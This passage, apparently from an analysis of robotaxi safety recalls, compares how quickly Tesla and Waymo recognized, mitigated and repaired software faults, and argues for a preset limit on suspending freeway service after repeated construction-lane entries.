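| Tesla, false braking, 2021 | Less than a day | Hours | At most 19 days |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 33 days | None before the repair | 56 days |
| Waymo, freeway construction, spring 2026 | No single release | 9 days | 79 days, but similar events returned |
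| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | No single release | Same day | Unfinished when Waymo filed the recall 16 days later |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | No single release identified | Up to 41 days | Unfinished at the end of November |

Wireless installation accounted for only a small part of the longer delays. Waymo took 13 days to install its June freeway software, and the first installation came almost a month after the May 18 incidents. Most of the time that could be saved is in recognizing a fault, finding its cause and testing the repair.

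Tesla was unusually fast at all of these, but engineers could reproduce its fault in an evening. Finding out why a car sometimes drives between cones is much harder, and Waymo had good reason not to rush that repair. It could still have restricted freeway driving in the autumn well before November 11. After seven cars entered construction lanes on one day in May, it restricted freeway driving the next day and did not begin to resume it for 37 days. That is a major disruption for a robotaxi service, and it may be harder to justify when incidents occur one or two at a time. A limit chosen in advance, such as suspending freeway service after the third construction-lane entry in a month, would make the decision less dependent on how alarming the latest incident looks.
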